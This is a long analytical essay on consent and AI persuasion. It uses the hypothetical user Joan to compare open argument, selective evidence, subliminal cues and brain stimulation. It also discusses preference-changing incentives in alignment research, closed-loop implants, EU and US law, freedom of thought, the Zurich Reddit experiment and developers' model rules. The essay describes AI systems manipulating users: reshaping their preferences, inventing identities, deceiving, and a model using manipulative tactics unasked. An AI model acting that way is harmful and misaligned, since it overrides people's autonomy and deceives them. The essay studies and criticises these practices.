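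Her approval raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that a course of pulses also has a 50% chance of suiting someone, but leaves nearly everyone glad: 99% of the people it suits and 90% of the people it doesn't. Approval then raises the probability only to about 52%. Regret would be much stronger evidence, because it would lower the probability that the pulses suited Joan to about 9%. A company that uses such pulses should therefore give little weight to its satisfaction scores and much more to its complaints.

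Teaching can produce approval too. Someone who comes to love opera through a course is glad she took it, partly because the course changed her taste. But many people take such courses and stay bored, so the course didn't guarantee her approval. She can also say what she now hears in the music, and her friends can listen for it. After the brain stimulation, Joan can recite reasons for giving, but she would have been just as glad if the pulses had made her devoted to something worthless.

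Not knowing what the future will be like is a problem even when nobody manipulates anyone. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines you being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that they love it and that you can't understand it until you try. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you could learn no other way, and would change what you care about. Paul argues that you can't make this choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining both lives and comparing them, because you can't imagine life as a vampire. Your friends' reports don't settle the matter, since they now have the tastes of vampires. She thinks the decision to have a child is similar.

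People can validly consent to a transformative change even though they can't know beforehand what it will be like. Deaf people, another of Paul's examples, validly agree to cochlear implants without knowing what it is like to hear. They need information about the risks, likely effects and alternatives. Paul suggests that people can still choose such a change rationally if they choose it to discover who they would become.

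Joan could accept the pulses in that spirit, but her case differs from a new parent's because the AI has decided in advance what she will come to value and has designed the pulses to bring it about. The AI can't convey how her new concern will feel, but it may be able to predict how much she will give, which plans she will drop and which friends she will see less of. She needs those predictions to give informed consent, and the company has no excuse for keeping them from her.

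### Whose ranking counts?

Developers who want an AI to serve people usually assume that people's preferences stay the same while it serves them. Micah Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the AI's actions can change what a person prefers. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, θ) be how highly someone with preferences θ rates the AI's taking action *a* in situation *s*. An AI that judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment tries to maximise

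Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, θₜ),

where *t* runs over all the moments. An AI that judges everything by the preferences she started with maximises

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, θ₀).

If her preferences never change, the two sums are the same. If the AI can change them, the first sum gives it a reason to replace them with ones easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods can create this incentive, rewarding systems for influencing people in ways they would not want.

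A small example with invented scores out of ten shows how much depends on the choice. The AI has three options for Joan.

| What the AI does | Score from Joan as she is now | Score from the Joan who results |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, so she keeps her £333 a month | 6 | 6 |
| Makes her generous, so she gives it away | 2 | 9 |
| Makes her content with anything, so she keeps it | 1 | 10 |

Joan as she is now would rather stay as she is than become generous, by 6 to 2. The generous Joan has the opposite ranking. She scores her new life at 9 and would give her old one, say, a 3. Several rules could settle whose ranking counts:

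- **The present Joan's preferences decide.** The AI leaves her alone. This protects her from changes she doesn't want, but it would also let a 15-year-old's preferences govern the rest of his life.
- **The resulting Joan's preferences decide.** The AI makes her content with anything, which gets the highest score and which the present Joan likes least.
- **The preferences she would have had without the AI decide.** If she would have grown more generous anyway, the AI may help her along. But nobody can observe that other Joan, and the more of her life the AI has been part of, the harder it is to guess what she would be like.
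- **The present and the resulting Joan must both prefer the change to being left alone.** The AI leaves her alone. It would also have to leave alone a man who wants to keep his prejudices, even if he would be very glad to have lost them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including versions of these, and find that each one either risks influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. The scores may also not be comparable. The generous Joan's 9 may not mean more satisfaction than the present Joan's 6, because the two Joans judge by different standards.

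A consent rule requires the AI to ask the present Joan whether she permits the change, instead of adding up scores. Permitting the change is different from preferring its result. She may think giving away £333 a month is a bad idea and still agree to hear the case for it, because she would like to know if she is wrong. Consent therefore allows more growth than a rule that judges every outcome by her present preferences.

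But the AI can get around a consent rule by taking small steps. Suppose it asks Joan each evening to accept a change so slight that she doesn't mind it. After thirty evenings, she has become someone she would have refused to become at the start, and each time she agreed after the first, the earlier changes had already altered her. To prevent this, Joan would have to set a limit on the total change before the first step, and the AI could not treat her later agreement as enough to raise it.

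### Implants that go beyond the agreement

A device can also change after a person has agreed to it. *Closed-loop* implants record brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response, without anyone directing them. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary patient, X, who gets such an implant for depression. Her doctor tells her that it will learn and adapt, and that it is meant to steady her mood through the serotonin system, which her antidepressants also acted on. Months later, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and, for the first time, stimulates reward circuits that use dopamine. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

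Tesink and colleagues argue that X's consent to an adaptive implant didn't cover everything it might do, because a new pattern of stimulation can be a new intervention. They compare this to surgery. A patient consents to the removal of an ovarian cyst, and during the operation the surgeon notices spots that might indicate a disease that isn't life-threatening. If he performs a second procedure without going back to ask her, he infringes her rights. If X's consent had covered everything the implant did, she would have given it a kind of unlimited permission that medical ethics doesn't accept.

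Pausing the implant to get permission would be hard. Tesink and colleagues note that waiting for a doctor's approval could be harmful when a seizure or an acute episode is about to begin. Asking X once the euphoria has set in would be no better, because she would be in a poor state to refuse more of it. Engineers could instead limit from the start which circuits the implant may stimulate and how strongly, which would cause no delay. This might also keep the implant from finding the treatment that works best, and X could decide beforehand whether to accept that risk.

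Tesink and colleagues mainly ask who wrongs X. They doubt that it is the doctor or the designer, since neither controls what a self-learning implant does months later. They assume that the implant itself could be a moral agent in a minimal sense because it acts autonomously, interacts and adapts, though they grant that many philosophers disagree. It could then infringe her rights even if nobody could blame it. But people usually hold rights only against others. If the implant becomes so involved in X's thoughts and actions that the two form a single agent, the euphoria infringes her rights no more than an unbidden memory would. In intermediate cases, the two might sometimes act as one agent and sometimes as two, and it would be difficult to tell which.

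The single-agent view would give Joan less protection the more deeply the AI became part of her thinking. The company could escape this complaint only if it were also part of her, which it isn't. Tesink and colleagues set aside cases in which another person infringes the user's rights, and their doubt about the designer applies less strongly to a company that keeps updating its system and could have limited it. Merging with an AI would also be a very large change to Joan's mind, so the company would need her consent to the merger before it could use it as a defence.

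Patient X's implant did something she had not agreed to. Kiener and Douglas describe an implant that influences the patient's consent. Victor, a skilled pianist with bipolar disorder, gets a device that steadies his emotions but unexpectedly dampens his passion for music. Later it starts to make his fingers less nimble. Other treatments would preserve his playing, but he no longer cares about playing, so he keeps consenting to the implant. In another version, the implant doesn't affect his fingers, but Victor stops taking a drug that controls a tremor in his hands, because the tremor doesn't bother him now that he has lost interest in music.

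Victor would pass the usual tests of capacity. He is well informed and nobody is pressuring him. Kiener and Douglas still think it would be reckless for his doctors simply to accept either decision, because his indifference to music may not express his autonomy. They use the term *consent kinetics* for the forces that act on a person's consent after he first gives it, including the effects of the device itself.

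Many ordinary treatments also lead people to keep consenting to them. Someone whose antidepressants have made her life seem worth living will probably want to go on taking them, and few people find that suspicious. The drug has usually restored concerns she had before she fell ill, whereas Victor's implant has removed one of his. The pulses would give Joan a new concern that the AI picked for her, and that concern would make her more inclined to agree if the AI then asked whether she wanted another course.

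### Conversation guided by brain signals

An AI could also use a brain device to improve its conversation. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, consider language models that receive live signals from a person's brain. Such a model might help a paralysed person to speak, or simplify a lesson when a student's attention drops. It might also use what they call "precision semantic suggestion". The model would track involuntary signs of attention, emotion and mental effort, and immediately change its words or pictures to produce the intended reaction. An advertiser could adjust a slogan to signs that someone is inclined to buy, and a political campaign could look for the story that plays on a particular voter's fears.

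If Joan's headset could read her brain as well as stimulate it, the AI could begin a sentence about bed nets, detect a slight doubt she hasn't yet put into words, and finish the sentence differently. The narrow consent rule would not apply, because the AI would be reading her brain without stimulating it and changing her mind entirely by talking. But it would be adjusting its words to reactions she can't conceal and may not know she has.

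Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov make a conceptual argument and report no experiment, so the size of the danger is unknown. Personal details about the listener made a model only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Live brain signals might be much more useful than details such as age and political party, or they might be too noisy to help.

Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov want consent to such systems to be ongoing and to have several layers. A user would give separate permission for recording her brain signals, for the particular ways the system interprets them, and for using other material such as her diaries. Joan's permission to read her brain for signs of a migraine would not let the AI use the same readings to choose its arguments.

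Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov also want users to be able to veto or edit anything the model produces. This is a good safeguard when the output is sent on the user's behalf, since she can delete a sentence she didn't mean. It is little help when the output is addressed to her, because she has already heard a sentence by the time she could veto it. They also demand a fallback channel, in which the user can communicate without the model's interpretation. A similar safeguard would be more useful for Joan, and the company could provide it by switching off the brain readings whenever the AI asks for her consent.

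### Which safeguards would help?

Kiener and Douglas suggest several precautions for Victor. His doctors could discuss the decision with him repeatedly over time, or weaken or pause the implant while he decides. Before treatment starts, they could also ask him how to handle his later decisions, which Kiener and Douglas call *meta-consent*.

For an AI that talks, the equivalent of pausing the implant is a waiting period in which it doesn't discuss the subject with Joan. The wait would have to be long, because over a third of the effect of one chat lasted a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. A two-week delay would guard against a rushed decision but leave much of the persuasion in place. No delay would help if the AI had produced a conviction that never fades. Pausing Victor's implant also has a drawback, because his mood swings may return and distort his judgement. His doctors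 therefore can't consult him in a neutral state, whether the implant is on or off.

An advance directive records what a person wants before they change. People mostly use them to tell doctors how to treat them if they lose the ability to decide, and philosophers disagree about how much authority they should have. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia who seems to enjoy every day. Suppose that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might get once she had dementia. Dworkin thinks her doctors should respect it, because it expresses her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that this sacrifices a contented woman to the values of someone who no longer exists in the same form.

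Joan's case differs because the generous Joan is competent, and an instruction that stopped her from giving away her own money would treat her as incompetent. But Joan can write a directive that binds the AI instead. Before the conversations begin, she could instruct the company that the AI must not try to raise her giving above 5% of her income, whatever she says later, unless she has gone six months without hearing from it on the subject and has talked to somebody else. The generous Joan could still give the charity as much as she liked. The directive also limits how far a series of small agreements could change her in total. Its weakness is that Joan has to foresee which of her values the AI might try to change, and few people would think to list something as specific as their attitude to bed nets.

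Independent advice doesn't require such foresight. A company that wants to change Joan's mind is a poor choice to explain the change and record her agreement. Someone who gains nothing from her answer could do both. A second AI might match the first in speed and knowledge, but one from the same company would hardly be independent, and any AI able to talk her out of the pulses could be shaping her too. The adviser would also need to know what Joan was like before. Someone who met only the devoted Joan would find her sincere and well informed, and might see no reason to hesitate. An old friend, or a statement Joan wrote at the start, could show how much she had changed.

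Kiener and Douglas would apply similar scrutiny to withdrawal of consent. They think Victor's doctors should normally stop his tremor drug only after discussing the decision with him several times, although they accept that the doctors may not be able to treat him against his will in the end. This is sensible for a medical team that has no stake in the outcome, but a company could use it to keep people from leaving, much as some firms make customers click through page after page to cancel a subscription. If Joan tells the AI to stop, it should stop at once, and any discussion should come afterwards, with someone other than the AI.

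Stopping the pulses would not undo their effect if it is permanent. The company could offer to reverse the change with another course of pulses. That would alter Joan's mind again, so it would need her consent, and the generous Joan would probably refuse.

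## How do laws, research ethics and AI developers' rules draw the line?

Lawmakers, ethics committees and AI companies have written rules that affect what Joan's AI may do to her, but few of these rules depend only on whether she agreed. Some apply because of the technique the AI uses, others because of the data a device collects or because the persuader is doing research.

### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

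The law that comes closest to Joan's case is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions. The ban applies only if all of them hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
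3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
4. Her distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national regulators use them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* lists the same conditions for German companies.

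Suppose Joan moves to Dublin with her AI, so that EU law applies. The condition about techniques clearly covers the hidden cue. The European Commission calls a technique subliminal if the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions or opinions. One of its examples is an image hidden inside another image.

The selected evidence could count as deceptive even though it contains nothing false. The European Commission recommends using EU consumer law as a guide to interpreting the ban, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to deceive or manipulate anyone. It can also cover an AI that picked up manipulative tactics from its training data, unless the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable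 precautions.

Recital 29 of the Act, part of the preamble explaining the law's purpose, mentions machine-brain interfaces because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. In the guidelines' example, a game with a brain-reading headset secretly trains players' brains to give away information such as their bank details. A pulse that instils a conviction is quite different from that game, but it leaves Joan at least as unaware as a hidden image would, so a court would probably treat it as a manipulative technique.

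An open argument appears to fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover "lawful persuasion", because material distortion involves some coercion, manipulation or deception. To stay within the law, it advises companies to disclose what their systems can do, give users relevant information and leave them in control. The status of an irresistible argument is less certain because the ban also covers techniques that a person is aware of but can't resist, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* discusses. But the technique must also be manipulative or deceptive, so an honest argument is probably lawful even if nobody could resist it.

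Because of the condition about behaviour, the ban would not cover some changes of mind. If the hidden cue had changed Joan's views on charity but she had never given any money, the AI would not have distorted any decision. Joan did set up a monthly payment, so her case meets this condition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the law was a draft, proposed extending the ban to the manipulation of preferences, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

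It is much less clear that Joan suffered significant harm. The harms that the European Commission lists are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it says regulators should consider how severe, lasting and reversible they are. Joan is content, she earns enough to give away £333 a month, and she can cancel the payment. The list does not include having one's values secretly altered. The Commission's guidelines also discuss a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the Commission concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm. So this ban would apparently let an AI change someone's values by a method they can't detect, provided that the change does them no significant harm. Data protection or consumer law might still forbid it.

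Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention consent, and Recital 29 mentions it only to protect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment carried out with the patient's explicit consent. The recital would cover Joan's migraine treatment, but not the extra pulses. If she had asked for subliminal messages to make her more generous, her request would not give the company a formal defence. It would help indirectly, because a person who knows what the messages will do to her can make a better-informed decision.

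In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. It left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but added two bans to the same article. One covers child sexual abuse material, and the other covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". European legislators can therefore write a consent rule into Article 5, but they have not written one for AI systems that change people's minds. One practical reason may be that a person can agree to or refuse a particular image, whereas a month of conversation has no obvious point at which to ask for consent.

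Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had so little experience with the ban. The report gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the rules on enforcement, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025. A year after the ban took effect, the Forum knew of no enforcement action. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to ban AI-generated personas that spread political messages, but the Commission did not think these met the threshold for a ban.

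### Reading a brain and changing it

A headset like Joan's might record her brain activity, stimulate it, or do both. Most recent laws about neurotechnology concern the recording.

California amended its privacy law in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive personal information. The law defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system and expressly excludes anything inferred from other sources (Horiuchi, 2026, *Governing Mental-State Inference*). Colorado's law is similar, but it covers such measurements only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. Montana and Connecticut have since passed their own neural-data laws. Consent matters more in these state laws than in the AI Act. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, while Californians can tell a company to limit its use of such data.

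All these laws regulate what a company may learn about Joan. If her headset recorded nothing and only added pulses, they wouldn't apply, even though the pulses do far more to her mind than a recording would. They also wouldn't apply if the AI worked out from her typing that she was starting to waver about bed nets.

Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution. According to Horiuchi, the amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and directs legislators to protect, in particular, brain activity and information from it. That wording is broad enough to cover stimulation, but the best-known case under it concerned recording. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a headset he had bought.

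In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which guides governments but doesn't bind them. Horiuchi points out that it asks governments to consider treating any data that reveal mental states as sensitive, including data from non-neural sources. That would cover what the AI learned from Joan's typing. The Recommendation also addresses companies that target advertisements at people without their prior free and informed consent. Here a rule about reading minds also limits influence, because the company may not use what it learned to choose its sales pitch.

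Rules on changing the brain are mostly older and concern safety. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to alter brain activity, even if it has no medical purpose. Manufacturers must show that the equipment is safe, and a doctor who uses it also needs the patient's consent. But this part of the law was written to prevent physical harm, and Douglas and Forsberg's example of the housemate with the magnets suggests that it could fail to cover a secret pulse that does no physical damage. Elizalde Carranza looks elsewhere for protection, asking in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* how the Act's bans apply to devices that use AI to record or stimulate the brain.

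Neurotechnology law is therefore close to the narrow reading of the consent rule. It gives Joan some protection from the headset but none from the hidden cue.

### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, seems to fit Joan's case. States may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but lawyers generally regard freedom of thought itself as absolute, meaning that no public benefit can justify infringing it.

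In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote that the right to freedom of thought is said to forbid forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts or impermissibly altering their thoughts. Courts have said little about when altering a thought is impermissible. It can't be impermissible in every case, because the right would then forbid the same ordinary conversations as the broad reading of the consent rule. Shaheed suggests considering, among other things, whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed and how unequal the two sides were.

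The stimulation and the hidden cue clearly violate these standards. The open argument is harder to judge because it conceals nothing, but Joan hasn't consented to it and the AI may be far more capable than she is. The selected evidence adds concealment, though a milder form than the hidden cue.

Another approach is to look at what the influence exploits. Ligthart's *Enslaving Minds* (2025) connects freedom of thought with the exploitation of mental vulnerabilities, and Horiuchi groups the article with work that focuses on the power to infer or manipulate mental states rather than the source of the data. This focus suits conversational AI because words can exploit guilt and misplaced trust as easily as a device can.

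An absolute right cannot be weighed against other benefits. If exploiting Joan's tendency to mind losses more than gains violated her freedom of thought, the children the AI saved could not justify it. The same would apply to a public health agency whose leaflet told smokers how many years they stood to lose. Judges who want to keep the right absolute therefore have a reason to read "exploitation" narrowly, and a narrow reading may not cover the selected evidence. The right also primarily binds states, so Joan would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her from a company.

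### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly tested AI persuasion on its users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which made the forum an obvious place to measure persuasion outside a laboratory.

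Between November 2024 and March 2025, accounts run by the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments were based only on the post. Others came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For a third group, one model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another tailored its argument to that profile. The accounts also used made-up identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

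Nobody told the users that they were arguing with a machine, that it might have profiled them or that they were in an experiment. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers instructed the model not to worry about ethics, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent.

In an unreviewed draft, the researchers reported that the tailored comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the untailored ones 17%, and those modelled on earlier successful replies 9%. Human commenters earned them about 3% of the time, but this comparison is rough because the researchers did not assign people to reply to the same posts. The small gain from tailoring fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal details add little.

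The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. An ethics committee there had told the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first defended the project, saying it had produced important findings at little risk. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it and could not have run a realistic test if users had known. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

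These users had asked strangers to change their minds, but they had agreed only to hear arguments from people who followed the forum's rules. A rape survivor's testimony persuades partly because listeners believe the events happened, so the users' consent did not cover an invented story. A human who made up the same story would have wronged them too.

Research ethics would have required consent even if every comment had been honest. Two people in a debate usually both care about the question, and either can drop the subject. Researchers, by contrast, want data, which they get whether or not the participant benefits, and in many experiments they assign her treatment at random. She takes a risk so that others can learn something, and consent lets her decide whether to be used in this way. It is also easier to ask for consent in a study than in a conversation, because a study is planned and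 has a clear start.

Ethics committees sometimes let researchers mislead participants if the risk is low, the study is valuable, no honest method would work, and the researchers explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues hid the AI's goal from participants, but those people had at least agreed to take part in a study. The Zurich researchers had alternatives to experimenting on the forum's users. OpenAI had tested its models on old posts from the same forum and asked paid raters to judge the replies.

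So the requirement depends on the persuader's purpose. If university researchers used Joan's AI to study the open argument, they would have to ask her first. If a company ran the same conversation as part of its product and counted how many users signed up to give, research ethics rules would usually not apply, because most companies have no ethics committee overseeing such tests. The difference reflects what society can reasonably ask of universities, not anything that happens to Joan, and it leaves the company free to learn the same things about persuasion without asking anyone.

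### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for how their models should influence people. These rules apply to everyday conversations, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's capacity to reason. It should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, which would rule out the selected evidence. The constitution includes a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to asking whether the influence would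 still work if the person knew about it.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be cautious about honest persuasion. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people think for themselves. McKenna has much the same worry about the marketplace of arguments. An AI that followed this advice would be unlikely to spend a month trying to convince Joan about bed nets if she had only asked for recipes.

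OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, took a similar position in the versions published during 2025. It bars a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or stressing some viewpoints while omitting others. It lets a model write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material meant to manipulate the views of particular people or groups. The rule about agendas alone might not stop a charity that built a fundraising app on the model from telling the model to make a one-sided case, because the agenda would be the charity's, not the model's.

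A user's request can make a one-sided answer acceptable under both documents. If Joan asks for the strongest possible case for bed nets, or wants to practise debating, the model may leave out the other side because she knows what she is getting. Neither document treats a user's agreement as general permission to manipulate her. Under both, consent therefore has some effect on what counts as misleading, but much less on whether the model may exploit a user's weakness.

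A model may not follow its developer's written rules. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics without being asked to. A company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes, and users can't sue it for breaking them as they might if it broke a law.

The table shows where the four versions of Joan's story would probably fall.

| Rule | Open argument | Selected evidence | Hidden cue | Brain stimulation |
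|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Banned if deceptive and seriously harmful | Banned if seriously harmful | Banned if seriously harmful |
| US neural-data laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the headset also records |
| Freedom of thought | Probably allowed | Unclear | Violation | Violation |
| Research ethics, if it is a study | Needs consent | Needs consent, perhaps with approved deception | Needs consent, perhaps with approved deception | Needs consent |
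| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules | Allowed if Joan asks, otherwise discouraged | Ruled out unless she asks for one side | Ruled out | Ruled out |

### A rule that ignores where the data came from

The neural-data laws treat identical information differently depending on its source, and Horiuchi proposes to end this. He describes an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software could have calculated the score from brain signals recorded by a wearable device, or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both cases, but a neural-data law might cover only the brain signals.

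His rules would apply whenever technology produces or shapes a claim about an identifiable person's mind and someone treats that claim as evidence of how she thinks, feels or decides. They would cover false claims too, since a person can lose a job over a false score. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions would then determine how strictly to regulate the practice. An app that tracks its user's mood and keeps the results on her phone would have to meet only basic requirements, such as explaining how uncertain those results are. Continuous monitoring or an invasive sensor would add requirements. The strictest would apply to uses that affect jobs, insurance or policing, and to uses where a mistake could do serious damage that is hard to reverse. Implants would carry extra requirements for surgery, maintenance and removal, but the level of regulation would not depend on whether a practice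 involves the brain.

Horiuchi would presumptively prohibit two kinds of practice. The first is a *closed-loop intervention* without consent, in which a system infers something about a person's mind from her signals or behaviour and acts on it with no separate human decision in between. The prohibition applies only if the action could redirect something important, such as her treatment or a major choice. In the second, a system infers something central about a person, such as her mental health or political commitments, either in secret or when she can't realistically refuse. Someone then uses the inference to make a major decision about her or to manipulate her personally.

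The rule about closed loops lets a person permit one if her permission is valid, specific and revocable. Later agreement does not excuse an earlier secret inference, so the company couldn't win over the generous Joan and then rely on her approval.

Horiuchi's proposal works well for the case in which Joan's headset reads her doubts while the AI adjusts its sentences. Neural-data laws would cover the recording but not the conversation. Under Horiuchi's rules, inferring a doubt from her brain would raise the same questions as inferring it from her typing. In either case, if the AI then exploited that doubt to steer a major choice without her permission, it would probably be running a prohibited closed loop.

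But Horiuchi's rules apply only when an AI infers something about a person, and an AI can change a mind without doing that. If the pulses produced the conviction in anybody who wore the headset, the AI would need no profile of Joan, and the rules would not cover the stimulation. Nor would they cover a hidden cue that works on everyone. They would cover selected evidence if the AI chose the studies by predicting how Joan in particular would react, but not if it showed every user the same flattering selection.

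To extend the idea to influence, lawmakers would need a different starting point, such as any automated attempt to significantly change someone's beliefs or values, whether through words, images or electrical current. A source-neutral rule could then add duties for features that make the attempt worse, such as secrecy, physical risk or the lack of any reasons to assess. This would put Levy's weak parity principle into law, and the same rule would cover both the hidden cue and the stimulation.

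It would also cover the open argument and every honest chatbot that tells someone to see a doctor. Horiuchi can exclude ordinary conversation from his scheme by requiring a technologically produced claim about a person's mind. A rule on influence would have to distinguish giving good reasons from other ways of changing a mind, and knowing that the source doesn't matter doesn't help to make that distinction. Horiuchi accepts that where lawmakers can define harmful acts, including manipulation, rules aimed directly at those acts should take priority.

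The record-keeping part of Horiuchi's scheme would carry over more easily. He wants companies to record how they obtained each inference, including the task they set and whether the person cooperated. A company whose AI tries to change minds could similarly record what it showed each user, what it left out and what it predicted would happen. Joan's conviction looks the same however she acquired it, so an inspector who examined only the conviction could not tell whether an argument or a pulse had produced it. With the company's record, Joan could find out which of the four stories matched what happened to her.
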